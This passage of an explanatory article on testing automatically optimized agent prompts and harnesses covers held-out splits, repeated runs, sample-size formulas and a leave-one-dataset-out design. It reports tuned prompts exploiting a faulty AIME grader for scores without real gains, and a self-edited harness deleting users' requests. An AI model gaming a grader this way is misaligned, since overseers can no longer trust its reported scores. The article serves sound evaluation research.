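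| Version | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| With the ban on task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Also with the agent's feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Also with separate editing and merging | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The ban alone produced most of the held-out gain. Adding the agent's feedback raised the search score by 4 points and lowered the held-out score by 2.6, so someone who saw only the search score would have chosen the worse version.

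The finished harness also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's held-out score from 70.2% to 73.6%, although the search had used only GPT-5.4. But the held-out tasks come largely from the same software projects as the search tasks, and nearly half of the benchmark's tasks concern Django. Zhang and colleagues don't report repeating the search, so another search might give a different result.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, September 2026) ran its search on five benchmarks at once, including command-line work, software repairs and customer service at a bank. Each round used 12 new tasks from each benchmark. The same model did the tasks and edited the harness, and it was told that the harness would face unseen tasks and entirely different benchmarks. It could add at most 500 lines of code in the first round and 100 in the fifth. The table shows average scores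 on held-out tasks from the five benchmarks.

| Model | Original harness | After five rounds | Change, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

Xu repeated the whole search three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the final averages were within a point of each other, so the gain for that model is unlikely to come from one lucky search. But the original harness was only 49 lines long, and the evolved one did about as well as Codex, which engineers had built.

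The GPT-5.6 Sol harness also gained an average of 12.5 points across five other benchmarks that the search had not used. Nearly all of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness put the full output of every command into the model's context, and long search results cut 65 of the benchmark's tasks short. The evolved harness shortened the output and solved 57 of those 65. Shortening output is a general fix, but most established harnesses already do it. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

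GPT-5.6 Luna's loss shows what can happen when new versions aren't checked. Its harness deleted old messages, including users' requests, to save space, which made its runs longer. The model wrongly attributed the longer runs to pointless repetition and deleted even more. Xu's system didn't prevent this because it accepts any new version that runs, without comparing its score with the old version's.

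A later stage of the same study tuned the GPT-5.6 Sol harness on a sixth benchmark, along with a few tasks it had already solved. One new rule made a category of tasks in GAIA2, one of the original five benchmarks, impossible to complete, and the GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. None of the previously solved tasks used in that round belonged to the affected category.

### Telling an improvement from a lucky score

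A search can also fail because it can't identify which versions are better. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined 16 searches on Terminal-Bench. During the searches, scores on the validation tasks appeared to rise by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues ran every version eight more times on the same tasks, the changes ranged from +0.4 to −3.2 points.

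These gains came from choosing lucky scores, as with the 20 equally good prompts in the previous section, and they disappeared in repeated runs on the old tasks. Rules that really suit the old tasks, such as GEPA's lessons, would keep their advantage in repeated runs, so detecting overfitting in them requires new tasks.

Zeng and colleagues found that some sets of instructions did work better than others on new tasks. They generated 100 sets and ran each 16 times on ten new tasks. The best set solved 57.5%, compared with an average of 49.2%, and the sets differed by more than chance alone would produce. But in a similar collection, a single run per task identified the better of two sets only 49.7% of the time, no better than tossing a coin.

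The number of repeated searches needed to compare two methods is approximately

*N* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference between the methods and *s* is the standard deviation of the score from one search tested once. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. On Terminal-Bench, *s* is typically about 4.1 points. Detecting a difference of 3.4 points, the median margin in the papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, therefore takes 23 searches per method. A difference of 6.6 points takes 6, and one of 1.2 points takes 181.

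They also ran AHE eight times with each model on four benchmarks. The table gives average scores on held-out tasks before and after the search.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 nano | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 64.7 → 69.5 | 56.0 → 55.2 | not run | 71.0 → 66.9 |
| OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents) | not run | 62.8 → 63.9 | 18.8 → 21.6 | 64.4 → 68.1 |
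| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | not run | 70.6 → 79.4 | 58.4 → 54.8 | 69.4 → 77.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | not run | 70.5 → 94.1 | 50.4 → 50.3 | 66.8 → 98.5 |

On Terminal-Bench, the gains and losses cancel out. This result comes from many more runs than the one from July and supports it. On ALFWorld, two models gained 24 and 32 points on tasks that were not used in the search. ALFWorld's tasks closely resemble one another, so a good procedure for one probably works for most of the others. The smallest model gained nothing on ALFWorld, and its SpreadsheetBench results varied between searches with a standard deviation of 12 points, so the result of any single search there is unreliable.

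### New tasks can share the old grader's faults

Held-out tasks don't help if the tuned prompt exploits a fault in the grader and the same grader scores the new tasks. Zeng and colleagues found this on AIME 2025, a set of mathematics problems. The grading program accepted only a bare whole number, so it marked many correct answers wrong because of their format. These are the results for GPT-5.4 nano:

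| Prompt | Original grader | Repaired grader |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 32.0% | 85.8% |
| After tuning | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Before tuning, plus one rule about the answer format | 86.7% | not reported |

A gain of 55 points shrank to 2 once the grader accepted correct answers in other formats. The original grader would have shown a large gain on new problems too, although the model had barely improved at mathematics.

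Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark where the tuned prompt gained more than 3 points, adding a single rule to the original prompt recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Where Zeng and colleagues found and fixed a grading fault, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Some gains remained, including 5 to 8 points on HotpotQA, where the tuned prompts helped the models find better sources.

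Similarly, if a rule about missing values raises a neuroscience score, the agent has started to follow the specification but hasn't necessarily become better at interpreting data.

### A protocol for testing a prompt

These experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. Separate the development data from the held-out data before anyone starts tuning. If several versions need comparing, use part of the development data to choose among them.
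2. Freeze the prompt. Save its exact text, the model version, the harness and the settings, and decide how to score the results.
3. Score the held-out data once. This can include many runs, as long as their number is fixed in advance. If someone reads the failures and revises the prompt, those data become development data, and the next version needs new ones.
4. Report development and held-out scores separately, and give the original prompt's score on both. A combined score can hide poor transfer, as it did with the 22 Terminal-Bench tasks.
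5. Repeat the runs. To judge a method of writing prompts, as opposed to one finished prompt, repeat the writing as well.
6. Match the compute. The long neuroscience prompts cost two to three times as many tokens as the short ones, so a fair comparison would allow a short prompt two or three attempts, with a rule for choosing among them that doesn't use the reference solution.

It also helps to check part of the results with a second grader that had no influence on the prompt.

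In *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*, Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026) followed much of this procedure outside programming. Ego development is a psychological theory about how adults make sense of themselves and the world. In the usual test, a person completes 36 sentences, and a trained rater assigns the person to a stage of development.

A program evolved scoring instructions for a language model, using 43,933 rated sentences from one collection. The final instructions had 75 rating scales, such as one for whether a response shows motivation from within. Madl and Cook-Greuter froze these instructions before scoring any other collection.

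| Data | Used to evolve the instructions | What was fitted to these data | Exact agreement with the human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43,933 rated sentences | yes | the instructions | not reported |
| 851 people's tests, rated by Cook-Greuter | no | the classifier that turns ratings into a stage | 86.1% |
| 47 people's tests, rated by another trained scorer | no | nothing | 85.1% (40 of 47) |

The 86.1% is a held-out result for the instructions but not for the whole system, because the researchers fitted the final classifier to the second collection, though they tested it only on people left out of each fitting. In the third comparison, they froze the whole system, and neither it nor the human scorer had access to the other's results. This test is cleaner, but with only 47 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 93%.

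The model had also trained on Cook-Greuter's scoring manual, and the other scorer had trained in the same tradition. Madl and Cook-Greuter point out that the collections contain the same kind of text from partly similar people, so the instructions could still depend on features common to the collections. The study has no comparable scores for the first collection, so it can't show how much accuracy the instructions lost on new data.

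The researchers published a digital fingerprint of the instructions, which would change if anyone altered the text. A fingerprint published with the results can identify the version used, but to prove that nobody changed the instructions after seeing the results, the researchers would have had to publish it before scoring.

### Leaving out one neuroscience dataset at a time

With only eight neuroscience datasets, setting aside three or four for testing would leave little to learn from. Leave-one-dataset-out testing uses all eight for both learning and testing. Someone writes a revision of the prompt after studying failures on seven datasets, freezes it and scores it on the eighth. The process repeats until every dataset has been left out once.

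For one agent, the experiment would work like this:

1. Run the original prompt three times on each dataset, for 24 runs.
2. Write eight revisions. The author of the first sees everything except the Allen2P runs, the author of the second everything except the Lee2025 runs, and so on.
3. Score each revision three times on the dataset its author did not see, for another 24 runs.

The first 24 runs provide both the failures to study and the scores for comparison. The two agents together would need 96 runs.

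Each of the eight revisions needs a different author, because someone who has studied the failures on Allen2P would carry that knowledge into the revision that leaves Allen2P out. Zhang and Branson have seen all eight datasets, so they can't write any of the revisions. A language model could write each one in a new session, as long as it has no access to the published study and wasn't trained on it. The original prompt can't draw on these datasets either, which rules out the maximal prompt because Zhang and Branson developed it on Zhong2025.

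Both prompts should use the same variable definitions for each dataset, and whoever writes the definitions should do so before seeing any runs on that dataset. Otherwise, the definitions could bring information about failures in those runs into the test. The people judging the decisions should not know which prompt produced them.

This design measures how well the revisions transfer, and a further 24 runs per agent would measure overfitting. Each revision would also be scored on one dataset that its author did see. The revision that leaves out Allen2P could be scored on Lee2025, the one that leaves out Lee2025 on Majnik2025, and so on, with the last scored on Allen2P. Every dataset would then have results from three prompts. Here is an invented example:

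| Prompt | Acceptable decisions, average over eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Revision whose author had not seen the dataset | 84% |
| Revision whose author had seen the dataset | 89% |

The revisions raise scores by an average of 9 points on datasets their authors saw and 4 points on datasets they didn't, so 5 of the 9 points are overfitting. Both averages cover the same eight datasets, so a difficult dataset can't distort the comparison.

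The result averages over eight different revisions, so it measures the method of revising prompts rather than any single prompt. A final prompt written from all eight datasets would still be untested, although the experiment would suggest how it might perform.

Eight datasets also limit how strong the statistical evidence can be. A sign test counts how many datasets improved. If the revisions made no difference and there were no ties, each dataset would be equally likely to go up or down. The chance that all eight would move in the same direction is

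2 × (1/2)<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.008.

A two-sided sign test therefore can't give a *p*-value below 0.008. If results improve on seven datasets and get worse on one, *p* is 0.07. More runs per dataset make each result more precise but don't change these limits. The evidence is probably somewhat weaker than these *p*-values suggest, because the test treats the eight results as independent, while any two revisions share six of their seven development datasets.

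Leaving out a dataset also can't reveal rules that suit all eight. Those would still need a test outside the benchmark.
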